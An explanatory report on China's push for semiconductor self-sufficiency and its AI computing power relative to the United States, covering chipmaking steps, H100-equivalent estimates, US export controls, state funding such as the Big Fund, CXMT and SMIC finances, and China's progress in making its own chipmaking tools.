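# China's drive for semiconductor self-sufficiency and its AI computing power relative to the United States

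## How does a chip factory's output become AI computing power?

China's drive for semiconductor self-sufficiency is an effort by the Chinese state and Chinese companies to make at home the chips, memory and chipmaking machines that the country has long bought abroad. A 2014 national policy set the goal of a world-leading industry in every part of the semiconductor supply chain by 2030. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the United States has tried since 2018 to slow that effort with export controls, which require a licence to sell listed goods or forbid the sale. Much of the contest now concerns AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models.

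Developers improve models in large part by using more computation. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* includes an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training computation comes from using more chips, 33% from longer runs and 27% from better chips, so the number of chips matters a great deal. Running a finished model for users also takes chips. McGuire also argues that computing power is the only American advantage, because China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity. Even if that ranking is wrong, AI's need for computing power helps explain why Washington targeted hardware.

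### From wafer to data centre

To make an AI chip, engineers first spend a year or more turning a list of requirements into a physical layout for one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes are named in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. Most design companies own no factory, so they send the layout to a foundry, a firm that makes chips for others.

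The foundry builds circuits in layers on wafers, which are polished discs of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. For each layer, a machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through a photomask, which works like a stencil, and developing the coating opens gaps that match the pattern. An etching machine removes the material under the gaps. Other tools implant substances that change the silicon's electrical behaviour, deposit metals and insulators, and polish and clean the wafer. IAPS counts hundreds of such steps, with inspection throughout, because contamination at any of them can ruin a chip. A factory's capacity is usually measured in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process.

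Machines then cut the wafer into individual rectangles of silicon, called dies, and test them. The share of dies that work is the yield, and it falls steeply as dies get larger.

A logic die, which does the arithmetic, also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which memory makers produce on their own wafers by stacking memory dies and running vertical connections through the silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's supply. In the last stage of manufacture, advanced packaging, a factory sets logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compared Huawei's and Nvidia's production in 2026, puts the largest possible logic die at about 850 square millimetres. Because of this limit, designers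 now join several logic dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, has two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

The finished chip goes onto a circuit board, into a server and then into a data centre, which supplies the network, cooling and electricity. Making and installing chips takes time. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip that uses it, so a memory line that opens in August adds nothing to that year's output of finished chips.

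Eight companies matter most to the comparison between China and the United States:

| Company | Home | Part in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | United States | Designs the chips that provide most of the world's AI computing power |
| Huawei | China | Designs the Ascend series, the leading Chinese AI chips |
| Cambricon | China | Designs AI chips and competes with Huawei for Chinese-made memory |
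| TSMC | Taiwan | Foundry that makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, including Nvidia's |
| SMIC | China | China's leading foundry and Huawei's manufacturing partner |
| CXMT | China | China's largest memory maker, now expanding into HBM |
| ASML | Netherlands | Makes lithography machines, and is the only maker of the most advanced kind |
| Naura | China | Makes chipmaking tools |

"American" computing power is therefore American mainly by design and ownership. TSMC fabricates most of it in Taiwan.

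### Printing small features without the best machines

The wavelength of light in a lithography machine limits how fine a pattern it can print. The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light, which can print features as small as 38 nanometres, according to ASML's *Light and lasers*. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, a wavelength about 14 times shorter. China has bought many DUV machines, but export bans have kept EUV out of the country since its introduction, as heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* notes.

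A factory with only DUV can still make patterns finer than one exposure allows by multipatterning, which means printing a single layer in several passes. In the simplest version, it prints every second line, then shifts the mask and prints the lines between. In a self-aligned version, it deposits a thin film on both sides of each printed line and then removes the line, which leaves two lines in place of one, or four if the process is repeated.

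Each extra pass requires its own coating, etching and cleaning. *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*, written when 10-nanometre chips were new, reports that a leading multipatterning process needs up to twice as many exposures in total as one that uses EUV. If lithography machines limit a factory's output, doubling the exposures halves the number of wafers it can process. Extra passes also lower yield, because each must line up with the one before it and alignment errors build up. IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* lists this build-up among the problems that EUV reduces.

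SMIC's newest process, N+3, shows how much density this method can achieve. It fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against 108 million for TSMC's N6, which prints several layers with EUV. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* rightly calls this an indisputable achievement. But SMIC uses quadruple patterning on the tightest layers, and the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, who took apart a Huawei phone processor made with N+3, found that the process does not match N6 on maturity or cost. TSMC also now has a denser process, used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, with roughly 224 million transistors per square millimetre.

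AI chips are much larger than phone processors. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* predicted that low yields would make N+3 unviable for AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has nevertheless used N+3 for its Ascend 950. It reduced each of the chip's two logic dies from about 665 square millimetres in the previous model to about 400, probably to raise the yield.

### The scarcest input sets the total

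Estimates of national computing power rest on one multiplication:

*computing power made in a year = finished chips × computing power per chip*

The computing power of each chip depends on its design and process node. Each chip needs logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging capacity, so whichever runs out first limits the number of finished chips.

Take an invented country whose AI chip uses two logic dies and four HBM stacks, and suppose that no package fails:

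| Input | Working supply in the year | Needed per chip | Chips it would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 2,000,000 | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| HBM stacks | 1,600,000 | 4 | 400,000 |
| Packaging slots | 700,000 | 1 | 700,000 |

The country finishes 400,000 chips. If each is half as powerful as some reference chip, together they provide the computing power of 200,000 reference chips. A second logic factory would only add to the unused dies. Doubling the memory supply would raise output by 75%, to 700,000 chips, the most that packaging capacity allows.

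A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) seems to have limited Huawei's output of AI chips in 2025. McGuire reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million logic dies that year but complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because of the shortage. At two dies per chip, that would have been enough logic dies for 750,000 chips. Other estimates of Huawei's 2025 output are much higher, largely because they assume more memory from abroad.

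Chipmakers can get around the limit set by their scarcest input in two ways. They can draw on a stockpile of foreign dies or memory, which adds to supply only once, or they can redesign the chip to use more plentiful parts. For example, half of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 probably use slower, more plentiful memory instead of HBM. An estimate based on a single input, such as memory, is an upper bound because logic or packaging may run short first.

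### The H100-equivalent

Adding up different chips requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), after the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it by peak arithmetic speed on paper: divide the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiply by the number of chips. The H100 manages 1,979 trillion. Huawei's Ascend 950DT manages about 1,000 trillion and so counts as 0.5 H100e; a million of them would be 500,000 H100e. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. (Huawei's older 910C has no native support for the 8-bit format in question, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's.)

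H100e does not account for memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the arithmetic units. Huawei sells two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same logic dies but different memory bandwidths, 1.6 and 4 terabytes a second. Both have the same H100e rating, although the higher-bandwidth version is far better at the stage when a model writes its answer.

A count of 8-bit operations also leaves out networking. A large model runs on many chips at once, and they sit idle while they wait for each other's data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times when measured in 8-bit operations.

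A chip's useful output also depends on software. In one SemiAnalysis test that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 or 9,228 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per second per chip, depending only on which program ran the model. Huawei's software is younger than Nvidia's, so its chips probably fall further short of their specifications in practice. According to McGuire, researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that Huawei's 910C delivers about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, even though its specifications are close to the H100's.

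Errors of this size make H100e a poor way to rank two similar chips, but they matter much less when the totals differ by a factor of twenty.

### A year's output and the installed base

A country's available computing power comes from all the chips it has made or acquired and still runs, not just those it made in the past year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country, which implies a total of about 2 million H100e. Counts of Chinese production exclude these smuggled chips.

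Because sales grow so fast, recent chips make up most of the stock of AI computing power. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. If growth holds steady at that rate, the latest twelve months account for 60% of all the computing power ever sold (1 − 1/2.5), and the latest two years for 84%. A country that falls behind in yearly output will soon fall behind in its stock too, unless it can import chips. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

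Epoch AI's sales figures count chips that are ready for installation, which must still be housed in data centres and powered before they provide computing power. A current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, and the rest of the data centre roughly doubles that, so a million chips need about two gigawatts.

### American controls up to December 2024

Before 2022 Washington mostly targeted companies. It put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, and in 2020 extended its rules to firms anywhere that used American technology to make chips for Huawei.

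The approach changed on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced controls on exports of advanced AI chips to all of China. It also required licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM (the ordinary working memory from which HBM is built) at 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory of 128 layers or more. The Bureau would refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories by default.

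American toolmakers have foreign rivals, so the United States needed allies to join its controls on chipmaking machines. According to Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025), Japan and the Netherlands joined in January 2023. Japan's controls on 23 types of tool took effect that July, and the Dutch licensing requirement followed in September.

The 2022 rule restricted chips partly based on how fast they communicate with one another, so Nvidia cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. On 17 October 2023 the bureau ended this workaround with an update, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), which dropped the communication test and added a limit on performance density and further controls on chipmaking tools. Nvidia responded with the H20, which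 has much less arithmetic power but keeps fast memory. Like the H100-equivalent, the new thresholds did not account for memory speed.

On 2 December 2024, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) set out controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 24 more types of chipmaking tool and three types of software, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. The stated aims were to slow China's development of advanced AI and impair the growth of its own chip industry. The rule of October 2022 had already covered chips, tools and the components of tools, although CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the controls of these years as blocking them one after another. HBM was not controlled until later, and Chinese firms used the delay to gather more than 10 million foreign stacks, which Epoch AI estimates is enough for one to two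 million Ascend chips. Washington has since changed its rules on the sale of finished chips several times, but those stacks were already in China.

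## What does the Chinese state pay for, and does the money speed up chipmaking?

China needs more factories of its own to replace the foreign chips and memory that export controls block. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and can lose money for years before enough of its chips work. The Chinese state helps cover those costs, often through channels that don't appear as budget items. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes these channels. It draws on Chinese policy documents, official statistics and the accounts of 5,377 companies on China's stock markets.

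Most estimates of China's industrial-policy spending cover all industries, because Beijing does not publish a detailed breakdown. Even the overall total is uncertain. The Center for Strategic and International Studies put it at 1.7% of GDP or more in 2019, and economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put it at about 4% in 2023. Much of the gap arises because the IMF economists valued cheap loans and land at market prices and assumed that unlisted companies get help at the same rate as listed ones.

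### The Big Fund

One channel belongs to chips alone: the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which buys shares in chip companies. It is one of China's "government guidance funds", in which the state puts up the first capital and sets the priorities, professional managers choose the investments, and private investors often join in. It has raised money three times:

| Phase | Launched | Capital (yuan) | Main targets |
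|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2014 | 139 billion | SMIC and other foundries, packaging firms, the toolmaker Naura, the flash-memory maker YMTC |
| 2 | 2019 | about 200 billion | Foundries again, above all SMIC; the memory makers CXMT and YMTC; more suppliers |
| 3 | 2024 | 344 billion | Advanced packaging, tools and materials, AI chips |

The three phases add up to about 683 billion yuan, or roughly $100 billion at 2026 exchange rates. The state invests this money as a shareholder and can get it back with a profit, so the subsidy is only the return it gives up by investing where a private fund would not, not the whole sum. The first phase had a reported return of 125% for 2014 to 2019, though DiPippo and colleagues call it an outlier among guidance funds.

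According to TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026), which summarises the Chinese trade press, the fund's third phase has turned away from factories for older kinds of chip. One arm now invests in packaging and reusable chip designs, another in tools and materials, and a third in AI chips. The tools arm has been the busiest, and put 450 million yuan into Tuojing Jianke, which makes machines for stacking and bonding the dies in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A shortage of HBM seems to have held Huawei back in 2025. The AI arm has backed a maker of networking chips and two designers of AI processors, neither of them Huawei or Cambricon.

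These targets match the places where export controls hurt most, but the disclosed investments are small. The investment in Tuojing Jianke, one of the arm's flagship deals, equals 0.13% of phase three's capital, and the packaging arm had disclosed only two deals by August 2026. There may be larger unannounced deals, but on the public record, most of the 344 billion yuan has yet to produce tools or packaging lines.

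### Local funds, cheap loans and tax breaks

Provinces and cities also run guidance funds. China had fewer than 100 such funds in 2014 and more than 2,100 by 2024. By 2025, backers had promised them over 13 trillion yuan across all industries, but DiPippo and colleagues report that the funds had invested only about half of it.

Local money matters more for chips than the fame of the Big Fund suggests. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) found that around two-thirds or more of China's 31 provinces had their own measures to build up chipmaking under each of the three five-year plans it covers. Beijing sets the goal and the provinces design and finance the programmes, so a national announcement usually doesn't include a spending figure. Goldberg and colleagues could put a figure on only one national Chinese chip policy, the Big Fund,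 and used a market-research firm's estimates for provincial spending.

Below-market loans are probably worth more to Chinese companies than grants. OECD (2026) describes a database of grants, tax concessions and below-market finance at 525 of the world's largest industrial firms between 2005 and 2024. The OECD's economists value a cheap loan by comparing the interest a company pays with what a similar borrower would pay on the open market. DiPippo and colleagues report that, by this measure, cheap borrowing was worth more than 2% of Chinese firms' revenue in 2023, the highest ratio of any region. Cash subsidies to China's listed companies came to about 0.29% of revenue in 2025. The samples differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap.

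A chip factory gains more than most businesses from cheap credit because it needs so much equipment before it sells anything. Across the OECD's sample, the average interest rate discount was 3.2 percentage points in 2023, which would save 1.6 billion yuan a year on a hypothetical debt of 50 billion yuan. In 2024, China's central bank also set up a 500-billion-yuan facility that refinances bank loans for technology and new equipment. Like the OECD's sample, the facility covers many industries.

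Share purchases and cheap loans help chipmakers survive, but a company needs profits to benefit fully from tax relief. Firms that qualify as "high and new technology enterprises" pay 15% corporate income tax instead of the usual 25%, and chip firms can get several years of tax holiday. Since 2023 all qualifying companies have been able to deduct twice what they spend on research. A profitable firm taxed at the standard rate therefore saves 50 yuan in tax when it spends 100 yuan on research, compared with 25 yuan under an ordinary deduction. A young memory maker with heavy losses saves nothing that year.

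Companies can also raise money from the public. In 2019 Shanghai opened the STAR Market, a section of its stock exchange for technology firms, which accepts companies that have never made a profit. By August 2025 its companies had raised nearly 1.1 trillion yuan. The state decides which companies may raise money this way but does not supply the capital. *中 CXMT, 3분기 매출 600%대 급증 전망…최대 4000억 자사주 매입* (곽, 2026) reports that the chipmaker CXMT raised up to 66.6 billion yuan in July 2026. China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026) reports that YMTC, another chipmaker, had cleared one of the steps before a listing by August.

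### Making customers buy Chinese

The state also steers demand toward Chinese products. Government agencies must buy Chinese operating systems, databases, servers and personal computers that meet a "secure and controllable" standard. In September 2025 the central government issued rules that give goods made in China a 20% price advantage in public tenders. If officials apply it by taking 20% off the Chinese bid before comparing prices, a Chinese-made server offered at 120,000 yuan counts as 96,000 and beats a foreign-made one at 100,000, though the agency still pays 120,000.

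Another set of rules pushes state-owned companies to try newly developed Chinese equipment. The manufacturer insures the equipment against failure, and the central government pays most of the premium. State-owned companies bought about 38 trillion yuan of goods and services in 2022, more than ten times what government bodies bought. A separate rule requires at least half of the tools in chipmakers' new production lines to be Chinese.

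The most direct state help for AI chips is cheaper electricity. Chinese AI chips need more power for the same work, and Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have cut power costs for data centres that use them. A national programme to move data centres to regions rich in renewable energy also offers favourable terms for power and land.

None of this produces more chips straight away. When HBM limits the number of chips Huawei can finish, a lower power bill affects who wants those chips and at what price, but not how many are made. Output rises later if assured sales persuade a chipmaker to build another line, or if engineers fix faults that only a paying customer would have found. There is a good precedent in the United States, where, Goldberg and colleagues point out, the military bought 72% of all integrated circuits in 1965. Orders like these gave young firms the chance to learn mass production.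 Chinese chipmakers had a harder time finding such customers while buyers could freely choose better foreign chips, so export controls have helped Beijing create demand for domestic ones.

### Less cash since 2022, and more orders

DiPippo and colleagues find that much of the support they can measure peaked around 2022. Cash subsidies to listed companies rose from about 80 billion yuan in 2013 to 240 billion in 2022, then fell to 182 billion in 2025. Corporate tax breaks, which they estimate as the gap between the 25% tax rate and what firms paid, fell from 367 billion yuan in 2022 to 308 billion in 2025. Government procurement began falling earlier, from 4.1% of GDP in 2016 to 2.5% in 2024.

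The main reason is that local governments ran short of money. They had relied on selling land to property developers, and after Beijing restricted developers' borrowing in 2020 those sales collapsed. Many local guidance funds had counted on the same income. (Some of the fall in tax breaks has a duller cause: profits weakened, and a company with less profit has less tax to avoid.)

Beijing has responded by mandating that companies, banks and public bodies do what it once paid for. A state-owned firm that has to buy an untested Chinese machine bears much of the cost of any delay or breakdown, and subsidy totals don't include that cost. The measured decline therefore overstates the fall in real support by an unknown amount.

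The totals also don't show whether chipmakers are getting less. Subsidies to listed industrial and information-technology companies fell the most in 2024. But semiconductor firms were still among the more heavily subsidized relative to their profits from 2021 to 2025, and the largest phase of the Big Fund began after overall subsidies peaked. The central government can still borrow heavily even where cities cannot. It seems most likely that scattered local support for chips has shrunk while central support has grown.

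The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, goes in the same direction. It promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in a short list of technologies, with integrated circuits first. It also aims for a "unified national market", which would stop provinces from protecting their own firms and building copies of one another's factories. In January 2026 the central government issued common rules for guidance funds, with annual reviews of where they invest, and in March it said that it would introduce a national list of subsidies that local governments may not offer. DiPippo and colleagues argue that rivalry between provinces wasted a great deal of money, but that in electric cars and batteries it also produced the speed and low costs that made Chinese firms competitive. They warn that Beijing may not be able to end the waste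 without losing those benefits.

### Why subsidies can work in chipmaking

The economic case for paying a chipmaker to produce at a loss is that engineers find the faults in a process by running it, so each wafer makes later ones cheaper. Private investors may refuse to fund the expensive early production, especially if competitors will pick up some of the lessons for free.

Goldberg and colleagues tried to measure this. They used 17,089 survey responses from chip designers, covering 2004 to 2019, which record what the designers paid for wafers, how many they bought, and in which country the foundry stood. From the prices they worked back to the foundries' costs with a model of competition. For given wages, quality and input prices, the model has two parts:

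*cost of a wafer = a constant × experience^(−0.36)*

*experience = 1 + own past output at that node + 0.18 × own past output at other nodes + 0.14 × the rest of the world's past output at that node*

Each time a foundry's experience doubles, its cost falls by 22%, since 2^(−0.36) is about 0.78. A wafer that costs 10,000 yuan would cost about 7,800 after one doubling and about 6,100 after two. A subsidy that brings the first wafers forward by a year also brings forward all the later savings.

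The last term in the second equation matters a great deal for China. A foundry learns only about a seventh as much from a wafer made abroad as from one of its own, but the rest of the world has often made more than seven times as many wafers as the foundry has. If a foundry had gained half its experience from foreign wafers and then lost that half, its costs would be 28% higher (1/0.78). Goldberg and colleagues suspect that this knowledge spreads through toolmakers such as ASML, designers who order from several foundries, and engineers who change jobs. Governments can block some of those routes.

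The 22% estimate depends heavily on assumptions about latecomers. If each foundry learned only from its own work on a single node, the same data would give a learning rate of 4.5%. The estimate is higher because Chinese foundries and other followers entered at low prices, which Goldberg and colleagues attribute partly to learning from abroad. Low prices could also mean that governments covered early losses. They say they cannot rule this out for China, although they find the same pattern in other follower countries. The survey also leaves out memory chips and stops in 2019, before SMIC had much practice at the nodes that matter for AI chips. It is good evidence that practice lowers costs, but we can infer little from it about how fast SMIC learns at 7 nanometres with restricted tools.

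The same model estimates subsidies as the cost advantage that remains after accounting for wages, inputs, quality and experience. This remaining advantage over Taiwan's foundries was about 6.3% for China, 6.6% for South Korea, 6.8% for Japan and 4.3% for the United States. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that China was not an outlier. They reached a similar view from their count of announced programmes, because China spent the most in dollars but South Korea spent more relative to the size of its economy. Both comparisons are weak evidence. The first counts the effect of anything the model omits as subsidy, and Goldberg and colleagues warn that the Chinese spending figures in the second are rough.

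### What money has failed to buy

Chinese governments have backed chipmaking since the 1960s, with modest results for most of that time. Their methods resembled those of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so a lack of subsidies cannot explain why China did worse. Goldberg and colleagues point to access to foreign technology. Japan's industry ministry bargained over foreign licences on behalf of its companies. South Korea's three chipmaking conglomerates struck 22 alliances with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985. Taiwan's government developed its early processes with the American firm RCA, and TSMC began as a spin-off from that work. Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

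All three of those economies were American allies. China had less access, and until the 2010s its home market was too small to persuade foreign firms to share what they knew. The push that began with the Big Fund in 2014 has looked more promising, partly because that market had grown by then. It also came while Chinese factories could still buy most foreign tools.

Some of the money was lost. In 2022 investigators accused senior managers of the Big Fund of steering billions to favoured firms and embezzling state funds. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor received large amounts of public capital that it was not qualified to use, and collapsed. Many local funds did little. Of 1,849 guidance funds that Wei, Ang and Jia (2023) examined, only 26% had reached their target size by 2021, and only about a third had made any investments.

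Honestly run funds also had problems. DiPippo and colleagues report that more than half of local funds made start-ups promise to buy back their shares if they missed targets for revenue or a stock-market listing, which made the investment close to a loan. Funds typically ran for six or seven years, but many firms of this kind need 12 to 15. Local funds must usually invest in their own area, so cities with no promising chip company paid for a weak one, and several cities paid for the same kind of factory.

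Econometric studies of Chinese industry as a whole also find little evidence that subsidies raise productivity. Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022) found that more productive firms were less likely to receive subsidies, and that recipients often took on more workers without becoming more productive. IMF economists estimate that misdirected support has lowered China's overall productivity by about 1.2%. OECD analysts estimate that subsidies account for about 60% of the global market share gained by expanding Chinese firms, compared with 22% for expanding firms in general. They find no significant gain in productivity or profit.

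Productivity is the wrong test for AI computing power, however, because Beijing wants chips that no foreign government can cut off and will accept expensive ones. The OECD's result suggests that subsidies do increase production volume, which is what a count of chips measures. Economists at CF40, a Chinese think tank, dispute even that in Pekingnology's *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China's Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*. They argue that subsidies mostly did not create China's new industries, and that these industries would remain about as competitive without them. That may well be true of solar panels or electric cars, but it is much harder to believe of memory chips.

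### CXMT, from losses to windfall

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, was founded in Hefei in 2016. The second phase of the Big Fund owns about 8.7% of it. According to Gasgoo's *CXMT Unveils the Aggressive Expansion of Domestic Memory Chips* (2026), the company made its first annual profit in 2025, nearly a decade after its founding. A guidance fund with a six-year life would have had to sell its stake well before then, and private investors seem unlikely to have waited that long for a newcomer in a market controlled by three large foreign companies.

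Then came a worldwide shortage of memory, as AI data centres bought up supply. CXMT's results for 2026, in billions of yuan, were:

| Quarter | Revenue | Profit for shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50.8 | 24.8 |
| Second | 99.5 | 52.8 |
| Third | 118.7 | 53.4–54.9 (company forecast) |

CXMT's revenue in the third quarter was about seven times that of a year earlier. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive attributed the increase to more capacity, a faster start-up of new production lines, and higher prices. Only the first two increase the amount of memory produced.

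Second-quarter figures allow a rough split of CXMT's revenue growth between higher prices and a larger market share. Global Times' *Two memory chipmakers push ahead with IPOs* (2026) reports that the company's first-quarter revenue rose 719% on the year, and Reuters (2026) reports that its first-half revenue rose 874%. These figures imply that CXMT's revenue was about 9.2 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2025 and multiplied by 10.8 over the next year. Worldwide DRAM revenue multiplied by 4.85 over the same period, according to figures from CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council. Factories cannot expand that fast, so nearly all of the worldwide rise must have come from higher prices. If CXMT had only kept its market share, its second-quarter revenue in 2026 would have been about 45 billion yuan instead of 99.5 billion.

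The remaining factor is a little over two. If CXMT's prices rose in line with everyone else's, its output roughly doubled relative to the world's. This estimate is rough because the product mix may have shifted and some kinds of DRAM rose in price more than others. An analyst quoted by CCPIT says better yields, new capacity and more mature products were the decisive causes of CXMT's growth. These can explain the doubling, but not the other factor of nearly five, which CXMT would have gained without installing any new machines.

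The windfall nevertheless means that CXMT can, for now, build without the state's help. Its operations brought in 131 billion yuan of cash in the first half of 2026, according to Quartr's *CXMT (688825) H1 2026 earnings summary* (2026), nearly as much as the 139 billion yuan in the entire first phase of the Big Fund. Li's *CXMT eyes nearly US$20 billion profit* (2026) reports that the company expected a profit of 131 to 132.5 billion yuan for the first nine months. CXMT also has the proceeds of its share sale.

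The state has also done well out of it, at least on paper. In mid-October the stock market valued CXMT at about 3 trillion yuan. An 8.7% stake was then worth about 260 billion yuan, more than the whole of phase two raised, although only about 6% of the shares trade freely and a large sale would push the price down. Goldberg and colleagues make a point about method that applies here. In a 2019 study of chip subsidies, the OECD's analysts compared each firm's profit in each year with what a private investor would demand, and counted any shortfall as state support. CXMT would fail that test for almost its entire life. The test also doesn't account for the fact that a fund can lose on most of its companies and recover everything on one.

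But luck played a large part in this. CXMT still lost 2.3 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, and no planner in 2016 was counting on an AI boom ten years later. The luck may also run out. TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026) implies that chips which sold for 99.5 billion yuan in the second quarter cost about 13 billion to make. If prices fell by 80%, roughly undoing the past year's rise, the same chips would bring in 20 billion and gross profit would shrink from 87 billion to 7 billion. For the third quarter, the company forecast that profit would grow only 1 to 4% on sales that were up 19%. Beijing's willingness to cover losses may matter again before the end of the decade.

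YMTC's output is easier to measure, because figures exist for the number of chips it ships. China Daily cites estimates that it supplied 14% of the world's flash memory in the second quarter of 2026, third after Samsung and SK Hynix, and that its shipments grew 22% in a year. Two phases of the Big Fund own about 23% of the company. Flash memory stores data and is not used in HBM, so YMTC's success adds little directly to AI computing power. It is, however, a second case in which long-term state investment produced a major manufacturer.

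### SMIC still needs outside capital

SMIC matters more for the logic dies in AI chips, and its finances look quite different from CXMT's. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that the company had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8% of sales in China. A year earlier, revenue was $2.38 billion and profit about $192 million, according to *China's Top Contract Chipmaker Sees Strong Q3 Growth, Profits*. Revenue therefore grew 34%, and the 123% rise in profit implies a profit of about $430 million for the quarter. CXMT's forecast for the same three months comes to roughly $8 billion.

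Profit understates the cash SMIC has to spend, because it is calculated after subtracting depreciation on machines the company has already paid for. Even so, a quarter's profit is less than a third of the $1.5 billion that phase two of the Big Fund put into SMIC in its largest single investment. Because of the memory boom, CXMT no longer depends on its backers, but a foundry like SMIC, which sells at ordinary prices, still needs its backers' money to expand quickly.

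SMIC's factories are close to full, and it would find customers for every production line it added. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects a severe shortage of chipmaking capacity across the industry in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. CXMT is not short of demand either, and it has the cash for new factories. But the equipment it can install depends on which tools foreign firms may still sell to China and which ones Chinese firms can make. CXMT warned investors in August that further foreign restrictions could disrupt its supply chain and production.

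## How far has China got in making its own chipmaking tools?

Chinese makers accounted for 35% of Chinese chip factories' tool purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier and above Beijing's target of 30%, according to figures from China's semiconductor industry association cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). But the share varies a lot between types of tool, and a factory needs every type, including machines to print the circuit pattern as well as machines to etch it.

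The shares below are for 2025. The cleaning share comes from analysts Reuters cited that December, and the rest come from the industry association.

| Type of tool | Leading Chinese makers | Most advanced use reported | Chinese share of purchases in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and photoresist removal | Naura, ACM Research | No node reported | About 50% |
| Etching | Naura, AMEC | In use at 14 nm, in tests at 7 nm | Over 40% |
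| Deposition | Naura, Piotech, AMEC | No node reported | Over 40% |
| Measurement | SiCarrier | No node reported | 25% |
| Lithography | SMEE, Aishengna | 28 nm machines in tests | 18% |

Factories keep their tools for many years, so the Chinese share of the machines already on factory floors must be lower than these figures.

### Etching, deposition and cleaning

Naura, one of the first companies that the Big Fund backed, was the world's fifth-largest toolmaker by sales in 2025, behind ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. Its best-documented progress is in etching. According to Reuters, its etching tools had recently come into use on 14-nanometre chips, and by December 2025 Naura was testing them on SMIC's 7-nanometre line, the kind that makes AI chips. It also supplies etching tools for memory chips with more than 300 layers. AMEC, a smaller rival, increased its revenue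 and profit by more than 30% in 2025.

Progress in etching helps China more than it would help TSMC. Chinese 7-nanometre lines use multipatterning, so they need more etching tools, which Chinese firms have become good at making.

Chinese firms have a smaller share of the world market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that they had 11% of the world market for dry etching tools in 2024, up nine percentage points in five years, while American firms had 59%. If Chinese factories bought about 40% of the world's dry etching tools that year, 11% of the world market would equal about 27% of the home market. Chinese makers' share would then have had to rise sharply to pass 40% of the home market a year later, unless the industry association counts differently.

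Chinese firms' share of the world market for deposition tools grew from 2% to 7% over the same five years. Naura did best in physical vapour deposition, where its share rose from 1% to 10%, and Piotech gained ground in chemical vapour deposition. But Chinese firms had less than 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film almost atom by atom and is needed for the most advanced chips. So the 40% domestic share in deposition probably comes mostly from less demanding work.

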